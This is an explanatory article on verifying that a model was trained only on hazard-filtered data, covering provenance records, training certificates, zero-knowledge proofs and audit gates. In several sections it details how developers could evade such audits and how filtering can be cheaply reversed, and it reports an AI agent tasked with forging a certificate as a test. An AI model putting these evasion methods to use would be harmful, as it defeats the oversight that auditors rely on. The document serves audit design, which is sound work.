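The tokeniser's record lists 2,000 training shards with their digests. The auditor needs evidence that the training job read those shards and nothing else. Software provenance helps least with this link, because a build usually reads its inputs once and soon finishes, whereas a training job may read the same files for months, in an order set by its own software.

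### Between the manifest and a training step

Training is a series of small updates called steps. In each step, the model predicts the text in one batch of sequences, and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. At about four bytes per token, the 9.6 TB of filtered text contains roughly 2.4 trillion tokens. Each batch contains 2,000 sequences of 4,000 tokens, so the job needs about 300,000 steps to read everything once.

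A program called the data loader assembles the batches. If the job has several data sources, the loader follows mixture weights, which set what share of the text comes from each one. A small change to the mixture can undo a lot of filtering. If an engineer adds a folder of scientific papers that never went through the hazard filter and gives it a weight of 5%, about 120 billion of the 2.4 trillion tokens will come from that folder.

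Documents vary in length, so many loaders pack them, joining short documents end to end and cutting up long ones to fill each sequence. The digest of a packed batch won't match the digest of any document or shard.

Mixture weights also affect how often the model sees each text. A loader that gives a small source a high weight will read it repeatedly and may never finish a large source. The manifest would be the same whether the model saw a shard once, four times or not at all.

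Long jobs also crash, and engineers restart them from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. The loader has to resume from where it was in the data when the checkpoint was saved. If it goes back to the first shard, the model will see some text twice and may never reach the last shards. It is also easy to change the mixture during a restart, deliberately or by accident.

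### Three grades of record

The simplest record is SLSA provenance for the training job, with the training manifest listed as a dependency. This adds almost no overhead and reveals when an engineer launched the job with the wrong manifest. But it only shows what the developer gave the job. The loader might skip half the shards or read an extra folder without the provenance showing it, because SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies.

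A stricter loader computes each shard's digest before using the shard and stops if the digest isn't in the manifest. This catches corrupted and swapped files, and the loader's log records which shards it opened. Hashing a 4.8 GB shard at 1 GB per second takes about five seconds. Many loaders jump around within a shard instead of reading it from start to finish. They can copy the whole shard to a protected local disk and hash the copy before reading from it. Or the developer can build a Merkle tree over 1 MB blocks, which lets the loader verify each block as it reads, with a proof of at most 13 digests.

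Even this log can't show that the job used nothing else. The training script could open a second loader that does no checks, or the job could start from weights already trained on other text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. In both cases the log would still correctly record that the loader had opened and verified all 2,000 shards.

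The most detailed record commits the developer to the data in every step by storing a digest of each batch. The digests also fix the order of the data, including any repeats and restarts. At 32 bytes per batch, digests for 300,000 steps take up 9.6 MB. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, which logs how a pipeline handles each individual example and anchors the logs to a blockchain through a Merkle root. On an image classifier trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, FG-Trac added less than 2% to training time and produced 1.2 GB of logs over 100 passes, or about 240 bytes per picture per pass. At the same rate, logs for the 600 million sequences in the running example would take up about 144 GB. On two medical datasets, training a more complex model with FG-Trac took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long, partly because FG-Trac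 also saves data for estimating each example's influence on the model.

FG-Trac makes it hard to change a log after the event, but it doesn't address operators who bypass the logging. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its training ledger, which protects the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that the training was correct. A developer could log 300,000 harmless batches and train on different ones. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that ties the logged batches to the model's weights.

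### Repeating parts of the run

Repeating a training step with the same starting weights, optimiser state and batch should produce almost the same new weights, while extra text in the batch would produce different ones. An auditor can therefore test the record by repeating some of the steps.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed this idea into what they called proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the ordered data, the training code and the checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₀ and W₁, repeats the training between them to get W₁′, and computes:

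error = ‖W₁′ − W₁‖ ÷ average of ‖W₁′ − W₀‖ and ‖W₁ − W₀‖

Here ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights. Rounding differences make the error slightly greater than zero even for an honest developer, so the auditor has to allow a small tolerance.

A dishonest developer might try to construct a harmless dataset that leads to the same weights as the real one. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require a random seed that depends on the data:

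seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ ... ‖ r )

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the training examples, and r is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character in one example, the whole order changes, and the checkpoints no longer match it. In the running example, the developer could derive the shuffle's seed from the Merkle root of the filtered shards, which would tie the training order to the filter's output.

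Repeating training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also devised a test that needs less. A model fits text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades. The auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows the effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it. With 1% of the examples, the test used about 1.3% of the original training compute. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it could detect that a developer had left out even a small part of the declared data.

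The low-compute test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one of 18 stretches of training, the test found nothing unusual. But the weights had moved further than normal, and repeating that stretch revealed the addition. The researchers acknowledged that a developer could still avoid detection by adding a modest amount of text to a few stretches.

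The auditor in this scheme also needs the data, the code, the weights and suitable hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit had proposed a way to limit this disclosure. The auditor would hold only digests, and the checks would run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside communication.

Some developers disclose far more than that. EleutherAI publishes the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which allowed Choi and colleagues to test their method on models they hadn't trained, with up to a billion parameters. A published order is only a claim about what happened, but any outsider who also has the data, the code, enough checkpoints and enough compute can test it. A developer with a confidential corpus could give the same material to an auditor privately.

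### Training Witnesses: a signed record of every update

Choi and colleagues saved checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in their experiments. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) introduced a system that instead records every step and replays the training on the developer's own machines. The system produces a certificate that an auditor can check with little computation.

The certificate starts with a number used only for this run, along with digests of the initial weights, the optimiser's initial state and the program that performs each update. For every step, the recording software then does the following:

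1. It records hashes of the batch and compact fingerprints of the current weights and optimiser state.
2. The job performs the update, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The software computes a pseudorandom number from these records and the ones before them. At a check rate of 1%, this number selects about one step in 100.
4. If it selects the step, the software repeats the update from the old weights and the declared batch, and compares the results.
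5. The software signs each record, including a digest of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once.

The software uses the recorded results to choose which steps to replay, so the developer must commit to a step's outcome before knowing whether the software will check it. The auditor later confirms that every step starts from the state where the previous one ended, that the software chose the replayed steps correctly, and that the released weights belong to the run.

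Recording all the weights at every step would be far too slow. Instead, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. If the random matrix has 10 columns, a change to one row of the weights can leave the sketch unchanged only if it alters at least 11 weights in that row. Small edits therefore change the sketch, and edits that don't change it must alter more weights, which gives the replays more chances to detect them.

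The chance of catching undeclared data depends on how many steps contain it. Extra text normally changes the optimiser's state, which a replay compares in full, so checking 1% of steps gives a 1% chance of exposing each altered step. As with a random sample of shards, if the developer alters 300 of the 300,000 steps, the replays have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If it alters only ten, the chance is below 10%, although ten batches could hold 80 million tokens of hazardous text. Checking 25% of steps would raise that chance to 94%, but the developer would have to repeat a quarter of the training.

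Liu and Sharma tested the system with a 1% check rate. It detected added, removed and substituted text almost every time, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the altered text evenly through training, which makes it easier to detect than a short burst.

A developer could also edit the weights directly in ways that leave the sketch unchanged. A replay compares only one randomly chosen weight exactly, so that check would rarely catch an edit to a few thousand of 2 billion weights. The mathematical guarantee is weak here, and Liu and Sharma rely on experiments. They searched a 100-million-parameter model for changes that would alter its behaviour on chosen text without disturbing the sketch or its other behaviour. The sketch still detected every meaningful change they found.

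Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. With 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs and a 1% check rate, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. With the maximum slowdown, a 60-day job would take about 71 days. The GPUs in this test spent much of their time exchanging data, so the software could do some of its copying while they waited. Nobody has yet measured the overhead on thousands of GPUs. Checking the certificate is much easier because one processor core can do it as the records arrive, without storing the whole certificate.

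### What the certificate assumes

The recording software runs on the developer's machines, so it needs protection from the developer. Liu and Sharma protect one part of it, the attestor, with white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately obscure code. They assume that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the attestor. They tested this by asking an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They say this wasn't a professional security audit. A large AI company could devote months and its best engineers to the same problem, so an auditor would have more reason to trust an attestor that ran on attested hardware. The protocol also allows a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly, but Liu and Sharma chose white-box cryptography because it is faster.

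Data could also be hidden in two places outside the batches. The initial weights could already contain knowledge from unfiltered text. The auditor receives them and should confirm that they are random, for example by regenerating them from an agreed seed. The update program could also contain training data if it is large enough, so the software measures the program's compiled size.

The guarantee also requires an uninterrupted run. Verification fails if the job aborts, because otherwise a developer could abandon the run whenever the random number selected an altered step. Real jobs crash, so an auditor would need a rule for restarts. One possibility is to start a new certificate from the last checkpoint in the old one and replay the last steps that ran before each crash.

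The developer's disclosures determine what an auditor can check. Liu and Sharma distinguish between training on undeclared data and falsely claiming to have withheld a sample. The system can defend against both if the auditor has the training data and the model, but only against the first if the auditor has just the final weights. A developer that uses a hazard filter is claiming to have withheld certain documents, so its auditor needs access to the training data.

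### Joining the batches to the filter's manifest

A Training Witnesses certificate covers training but not data preparation, so a run on unfiltered text could have a valid certificate. The auditor still has to show that the batches came from the 2,000 training shards, whose tokeniser record links them to the filter's manifest.

The certificate contains two kinds of batch hash, and only one is useful for this purpose. The secure hash includes secret material that the attestor doesn't reveal, so an auditor can't recompute it from the shards. The other kind slides a window along the text and hashes the tokens inside it. With a window of 32 tokens, as in Liu and Sharma's sample code, the formula is:

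h = ( t₁a³¹ + t₂a³⁰ + ... + t₃₁a + t₃₂ ) mod p

The values t₁ to t₃₂ are the token numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. Anyone who knows a and p can calculate the same hashes from the training shards. To check step 120,000, for example, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Obtain from the developer the location of each of the batch's 2,000 sequences, such as sequence 217,002 in training/shard-01234.
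2. Read each sequence from its shard, after confirming that the shard's digest is in the training manifest.
3. Calculate the sequence's 3,969 window hashes and compare them with the certificate. Every hash in the certificate must have a counterpart, with none left over.
4. Find the same training manifest among the products in the tokeniser's record, and confirm that this record lists the filtered shards as its only text input.

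If the loader had mixed in a sequence from an old folder of unfiltered text, the developer could not give a valid location for it in action 1, or its hashes would not match in action 3. The auditor could check all 300,000 steps this way by reading the training shards once, which takes far less compute than training.

Requiring each window to come from a listed shard is a stronger test than searching the certificate for known hazardous passages. Changing one token in every 32 would change every window hash, so the search would miss a lightly rewritten document. The shard requirement would catch it, because the rewritten text isn't in the listed shards either.

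The join is simplest if the developer packs the documents before making the training manifest. If the loader packs them later, each boundary between documents creates up to 31 windows that appear in no shard, and the auditor has to reconstruct the packing to explain them.

The size of the window hashes is also a problem. Almost every token has its own 8-byte hash, so the hashes for 2.4 trillion tokens would take up about 19 TB, twice as much as the filtered text. If the developer fixed the sequences in advance, the attestor could instead record an ordinary SHA-256 digest for each sequence. The digests would take up only about 19 GB, and the auditor could match them directly against a Merkle tree of the sequences in the training shards. This would require changing Liu and Sharma's software.

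Window hashes may also reveal more than a developer expects. Anyone with a copy of a document can test whether its hashes appear, although Liu and Sharma describe their certificate as privacy-preserving. Neighbouring windows share all but one token at each end, so someone who knows a and p could probably recover the text from a sequence of hashes. A developer with a confidential corpus should show these hashes only to the auditor.

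### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that the released weights came from the committed shards, without relying on a trusted attestor or showing the text to an auditor. However, producing the proof requires a lot of computation.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The developer first commits to a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers a training example, its source, its licence and a digest of the code that prepared the example. A public random seed can determine the batches, so the verifier can work out which examples belong in each one. In a private mode, the developer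 instead proves that every example used is in the tree without revealing which ones were used.

This comes close to what the hazard filter needs, because the rules could exclude any example whose leaf names the wrong filter. But the digest of the preparation code is still the developer's claim. The proof covers the fine-tuning and not the filter run, so the auditor would also need the filter's provenance. Producing the proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, and checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

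Proofs take longer for larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system called VeriLoRA, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to full training, proving a two-month run on the same hardware would take more than 160 years.

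Proving a property of the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose test sequences and has the developer prove how well the committed model predicts them. For the operations covered, this took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long it had trained. An auditor could use the method to test a confidential model on hazardous text, but the result wouldn't show which shards the training job had read.

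*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to make proofs practical for full pretraining. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of the model's intermediate values at every step. A device that the auditor controls records the traffic between machines, since a developer could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that a sample of the calculations in them was correct. If at least 1% of the values were wrong, sampling 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal an error.

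The developer could also commit in advance to a digest of its data filter, or to a limit on how many documents a public classifier may flag. It would then run the classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset inside the proof. This could show that the training data as a whole resembled filtered text, though a sample would probably miss a few hundred hazardous documents among 2 billion.

Researchers have tested the main schemes at very different scales:

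| Scheme | Largest test | Cost to the developer or auditor | Evidence against undeclared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters for simulated attacks | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated training | Only where the auditor repeats the training |
| FG-Trac | A small image classifier and a medical graph model | Up to 2.93 times the normal training time | None if the operator bypasses the log |
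| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the normal training time | Strong if many steps are affected and the attestor is secure |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning with 2,048-token sequences | 16.8–31.2 seconds of proving per step | Cryptographic proof for the fine-tuning stage |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | An estimated 2–10% of the training budget | Proofs for randomly chosen steps |

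The last estimate is for a model with 405 billion parameters, and most of the overhead comes from making the training repeatable bit for bit. On eight GPUs, this slowed training of a model with 7 billion parameters by 1.6% to 8.2%. One common way of splitting a large model across GPUs would add considerably more overhead until someone writes a faster repeatable routine for it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how each weight should change) for a model with at least a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

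## Checking the whole chain as an auditor

An auditor who has separate records for the filter, the tokeniser and the training job still has to show that the records belong to one chain. SLSA makes tracing a program's inputs optional for ordinary software, but the chain in the running example has only a few steps, and the purpose of the audit is to follow all of them.

The auditor should start from the released model and work backwards. Starting from the filter could show that 10,000 properly filtered shards exist, but the developer might have trained the model on something else.

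### From the weights back to the source code

The auditor checks the signature on each record before using it, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the expectations before reading any record. Write down which signing keys to accept, the reviewed commit, the digests of the approved container, classifier and blocklist, the threshold of "0.80", the digest of the raw corpus's manifest, the numbers of shards, and the tolerance for rerun scores.
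2. Compute the digest of the released weights and find it among the training record's outputs.
3. Confirm that the training record lists the tokeniser's 2,000 training shards, with the same digests, as the job's only text. If the job also produced a Training Witnesses certificate, match its batches to those shards.
4. Look up every text input in the tokeniser's record among the filter's 10,000 outputs. The digests must match, and none of the 10,000 may be missing.
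5. Compare the commit, container, classifier, blocklist, threshold and input manifest in the filter's record with the expected values.
6. Hash the stored filtered shards and training shards, and compare the results with the manifests. Until then, the auditor knows only that the records agree with each other.
7. Rerun the filter on a random sample of input shards, and rebuild at least one training shard from the filtered text.

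Listing the expectations before reading the records keeps the auditor from talking themselves into accepting whatever the records contain. The auditor could also give the developer a dated digest of the list, so that neither side could quietly change it later.

The weights will often fail to match at first because developers rarely release a model exactly as it leaves pretraining. They fine-tune it and may convert the weights to a lower-precision number format. Each of these steps needs its own record. An auditor can repeat a conversion and compare digests, but further training needs the same scrutiny as pretraining because it can restore what the filter removed. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could fairly efficiently retrain a filtered model on dual-use material, which is knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

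The expected commit must be the exact one the auditor read. SLSA also allows verifiers to accept any revision reachable from an official branch, but that would include old versions of the filter with bugs since fixed. If the auditor relies on someone else's review, the source host can supply signed evidence of it. In an example from SLSA, the security tool gittuf issues a statement that one commit of the sigstore-js library reached Source level 3. The auditor should ask for level 4, which requires two-person review.

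Comparing manifests takes seconds, and hashing both sets of shards takes about five core-hours at 1 GB per second. The rerun takes far more compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus of about 550 billion tokens in a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. If GPU time grows in proportion to the text, filtering the running example's 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 12,600 GPU-hours, and rerunning 3% of the shards would take about 380.

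### Four planted faults

Suppose someone plants four faults in the pipeline, one at a time, and the developer's machines accurately record whatever they are set up to record.

| Planted fault | Check that catches it | Checks that miss it | Honest mistake that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter runs with a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.80 | Comparing the recorded threshold with the expected one, or rerunning almost any shard | Signatures and all comparisons of shard digests | An engineer forgets to change back a test setting |
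| The filter runs from an unreviewed commit | Comparing the recorded commit with the reviewed one | Signatures, shard digests and a check of the repository's name alone | An engineer launches the job from a branch with an unfinished speed improvement |
| Someone replaces one shard after filtering | Matching the tokeniser's inputs to the filter's outputs | Checking the filter's record, or rerunning the filter and comparing the result with its manifest | An engineer uploads a repaired copy of a damaged shard |
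| The job reads an extra data source that is absent from every record | Repeating training steps with the declared batches | All comparisons of records, and rerunning the filter | A default setting in the data loader adds an old folder |

A mismatch doesn't show whether someone made a mistake or cheated. In either case, the developer has to explain the mismatch and repair the chain, and the auditor can consider intent later.

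The checks become less reliable if the records are false. If the filter's record gives a threshold of 0.80 for a run that used 0.95, only the rerun will reveal the fault, but it should do so immediately. In the running example, about 16,000 documents in each shard reach the classifier. If just 1% of them score between 0.80 and 0.95, the rerun will remove about 160 documents that the developer's shard still contains. Rounding can't explain why a document that scored 0.93 passed a filter with a threshold of 0.80.

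A false or misleading commit is harder to detect. If someone changes the code after the cluster has fetched it, the record will still contain the approved commit, and rerunning the approved code will reveal the change only if it affected the sampled shards. The attestations on the malicious TanStack packages likewise listed the correct repository and workflow. But both workflow runs that published those packages had ended in failure, a status that standard verification tools don't check (SLSA, 2026). The auditor should therefore ask how each filter run ended and request an explanation for any shards that came from a failed run.

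Matching the tokeniser's records against the filter's can also miss a replaced shard if the tokeniser copies its list of inputs from the filter's manifest instead of hashing the bytes it reads. The records would then agree even though the text had changed. Rebuilding a single training shard would probably expose the replacement, because the shuffle puts about 100 documents from every filtered shard into each training shard, and all of those would be wrong. If someone changed only ten documents, the chance of finding any of them this way would be about 0.5%.

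Some unexpected documents are legitimate. For one model, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar. An auditor who required every output document to come from the matching input shard would reject such a run, so the developer should describe any substitutions in the definition of the build type.

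No check that compares records detects the extra data source. Repeating training steps, as Liu and Sharma's system does, would easily expose it if the job used it throughout. At a mixture weight of 5%, about 100 of the 2,000 sequences in each batch would come from the undeclared folder, so almost any repeated step would fail to match the recorded result. If the job used the source for only a few steps, the auditor might not repeat any of them.

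Without a certificate, the auditor can still check the loader log against the step count. The job's 300,000 steps are just enough to read the training shards once, so if 5% of the tokens came from somewhere else, the job can't have finished all the shards. A log showing that it did would contradict the step count. This check would catch an honest mistake, but a dishonest developer could falsify the log.

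An auditor today would probably have no certificate to check for a model much larger than those Liu and Sharma tested, and would have to decide how to proceed without one.

### When evidence is missing

*Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a March 2026 position paper by Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, proposes a "promotion gate" for such decisions. The gate is a program that examines a model, dataset or software package before it may enter a trusted environment, such as a training cluster. It looks for six claims about how someone trained a model:

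| Training claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset identifiers, versions or digests, and sampling rules |
| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration and commits |
| Dependencies and environment | Lockfiles, the container's digest and the versions of critical libraries |
| Hyperparameters | The optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and hashed random seeds |
| Computing hardware | The type of accelerator and hashed driver versions |
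| Run metadata | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the digests of the outputs |

The producer signs these claims as in-toto attestations and ties them to the digest of the finished artifact. Separate release claims cover matters such as the file format, malware scans and the permissions the model needs. The gate verifies any available signatures and provenance, scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes an audit record of the decision.

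In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by supplying provenance or repackaging the model in a safer format. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it instead.

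Data lineage identifies the training shards but doesn't cover how the developer made them, so the auditor should require equivalent claims for the tokeniser and the hazard filter. The auditor will also need the actual seeds and driver versions, since nobody can repeat a run from hashes of its settings.

An auditor could apply the three decisions like this:

- Allow the training shards if every required record exists and matches the expectations.
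- Quarantine them if a record is missing but the developer could still supply the evidence. If the cluster lost the filter's provenance, for example, an outside party could rerun the filter on the saved inputs and sign a new record if the outputs match.
- Block them if a record contradicts the expectations, or if the developer has deleted the files that anyone would need to fill the gap.

The quarantine needs a deadline. Without one, a developer whose filter ran at 0.95 would be better off losing the record, which leads to quarantine, than handing it over, which leads to a block. The gate should also run before training starts, when a missing record might delay the job by a few days. If the gap is found after training, it could make the finished model impossible to verify.

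The evidence an auditor finds may also fail to support the claim. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch warns against letting one passing result hide a failing one for the same claim, and against accepting a valid result for the wrong version, such as an approval of last month's blocklist when the claim is about this month's. Koch also recommends checking again immediately before acting, which here would mean hashing the weights on the day of release in case someone has replaced them since the audit. There is no evidence yet of how Koch's proposed design performs in practice.

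The promotion gate has not been tested either. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos plan to test it on compromised software packages, malicious files from model hubs and models with hidden backdoors. They intend to measure how many steps of each attack the gate detects, how long it delays each artifact, and how often it blocks harmless ones. None of these tests involves a false claim about data filtering, so even good results would not show how well a gate would handle one.

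### Publishing a verdict without the records

In a complete audit, the auditor sees the blocklist, the threshold and perhaps some of the hazardous text. The developer may have good reasons to keep all of this from the public. SLSA has a format for this, the verification summary attestation, which it suggests for companies that need to keep details of their build process confidential. A verifier checks the underlying records against a policy and signs the result, which others can rely on without seeing the records.

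A summary for the running example might look like this, with shortened digests, made-up identifiers and the fixed fields left out:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "released-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "a83e..."}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {"id": "urn:example:auditor"},
    "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "urn:example:lab:model-v1",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "urn:example:auditor:filter-policy-v3",
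      "digest": {"sha256": "77f0..."}
    },
    "inputAttestations": [
      {"digest": {"sha256": "2b9c..."}},
      {"digest": {"sha256": "e05d..."}},
      {"digest": {"sha256": "914f..."}}
    ],
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["FILTER_CHAIN_VERIFIED"]
  }
}
```

The input attestations are the records of the training job, the tokeniser and the filter run. Listing them is optional, but including their digests commits the auditor to having used those exact records. If someone later disputes the verdict, a court or a second auditor can demand the same records. SLSA reserves level names that begin with "SLSA_", so the auditor has to invent a different name for this result and publish what it means.

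Anyone who relies on the summary has to verify the signature, confirm that the key belongs to the stated verifier, compare the subject's digest with the weights, and check the format, the model's identifier, the result and the level. The identifier matters if a developer has two models and only one has passed. Someone could replace the unfiltered model's weights and summary with the filtered model's, and the digest would match, but the identifier would be wrong. People who use a model only over the internet can't hash its weights, so they would also need evidence of which weights the service runs.

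If the policy is confidential, readers don't know which checks the model passed. According to Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, Macaron, the tool that Dietrich and White used to rebuild Python packages, avoids this problem by including the whole policy in each summary. For a hazard filter, the auditor could publish the policy's general rules, such as "every training shard must trace back to an approved filter run", but withhold the threshold and the blocklist's digest.

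SLSA warns that the format gives no protection if someone, such as a malicious insider, compromises the verifier. A developer also has little reason to publish a failed result, so the public should treat a model without a summary as unverified.

### A valid record of a weak filter

Under SLSA, provenance is evidence of what happened, and someone still has to judge whether what happened was good enough. The hazard filter could pass every check above and still leave the model with much of the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

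An experiment with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as other language models learn from text, shows how this can happen. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed every protein labelled as viral from the training data. They then measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions of the effects of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

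The filtered model did almost as well on this test as the unfiltered model. Yet a provenance record of that filter run could truthfully show that the developer had removed all the labelled influenza proteins, and a reader might reasonably conclude from it that the model knew little about influenza.

The effect was also cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training the largest model on the removed sequences, which took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and at most about $80. They estimate that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. So even the 10,000 training steps that O'Brien's models withstood would not cost an attacker much.

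Filters also make errors, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the main difficulties of filtering, along with cost and damage to data quality. These errors may not appear in a record of the filter's results. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that a training set with "0%" unsafe images has 0% only according to the program that labelled them. Models trained on such sets still produced some unsafe images, even when the researchers changed the safety filter or used real photographs instead of synthetic ones.

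The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the filter works. The auditor can run it on documents that experts have labelled and that the developer didn't use to build it, then count the hazardous ones it keeps. The auditor can also test the finished model, but a poor test can mislead. On the standard multiple-choice test of biothreat-related knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions.

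The auditor should report these results under a different name from the chain check. The verification summary can include both. If a model has "FILTER_CHAIN_VERIFIED" but not "FILTER_EFFECTIVENESS_TESTED", readers can see that nobody has tested the filter itself.
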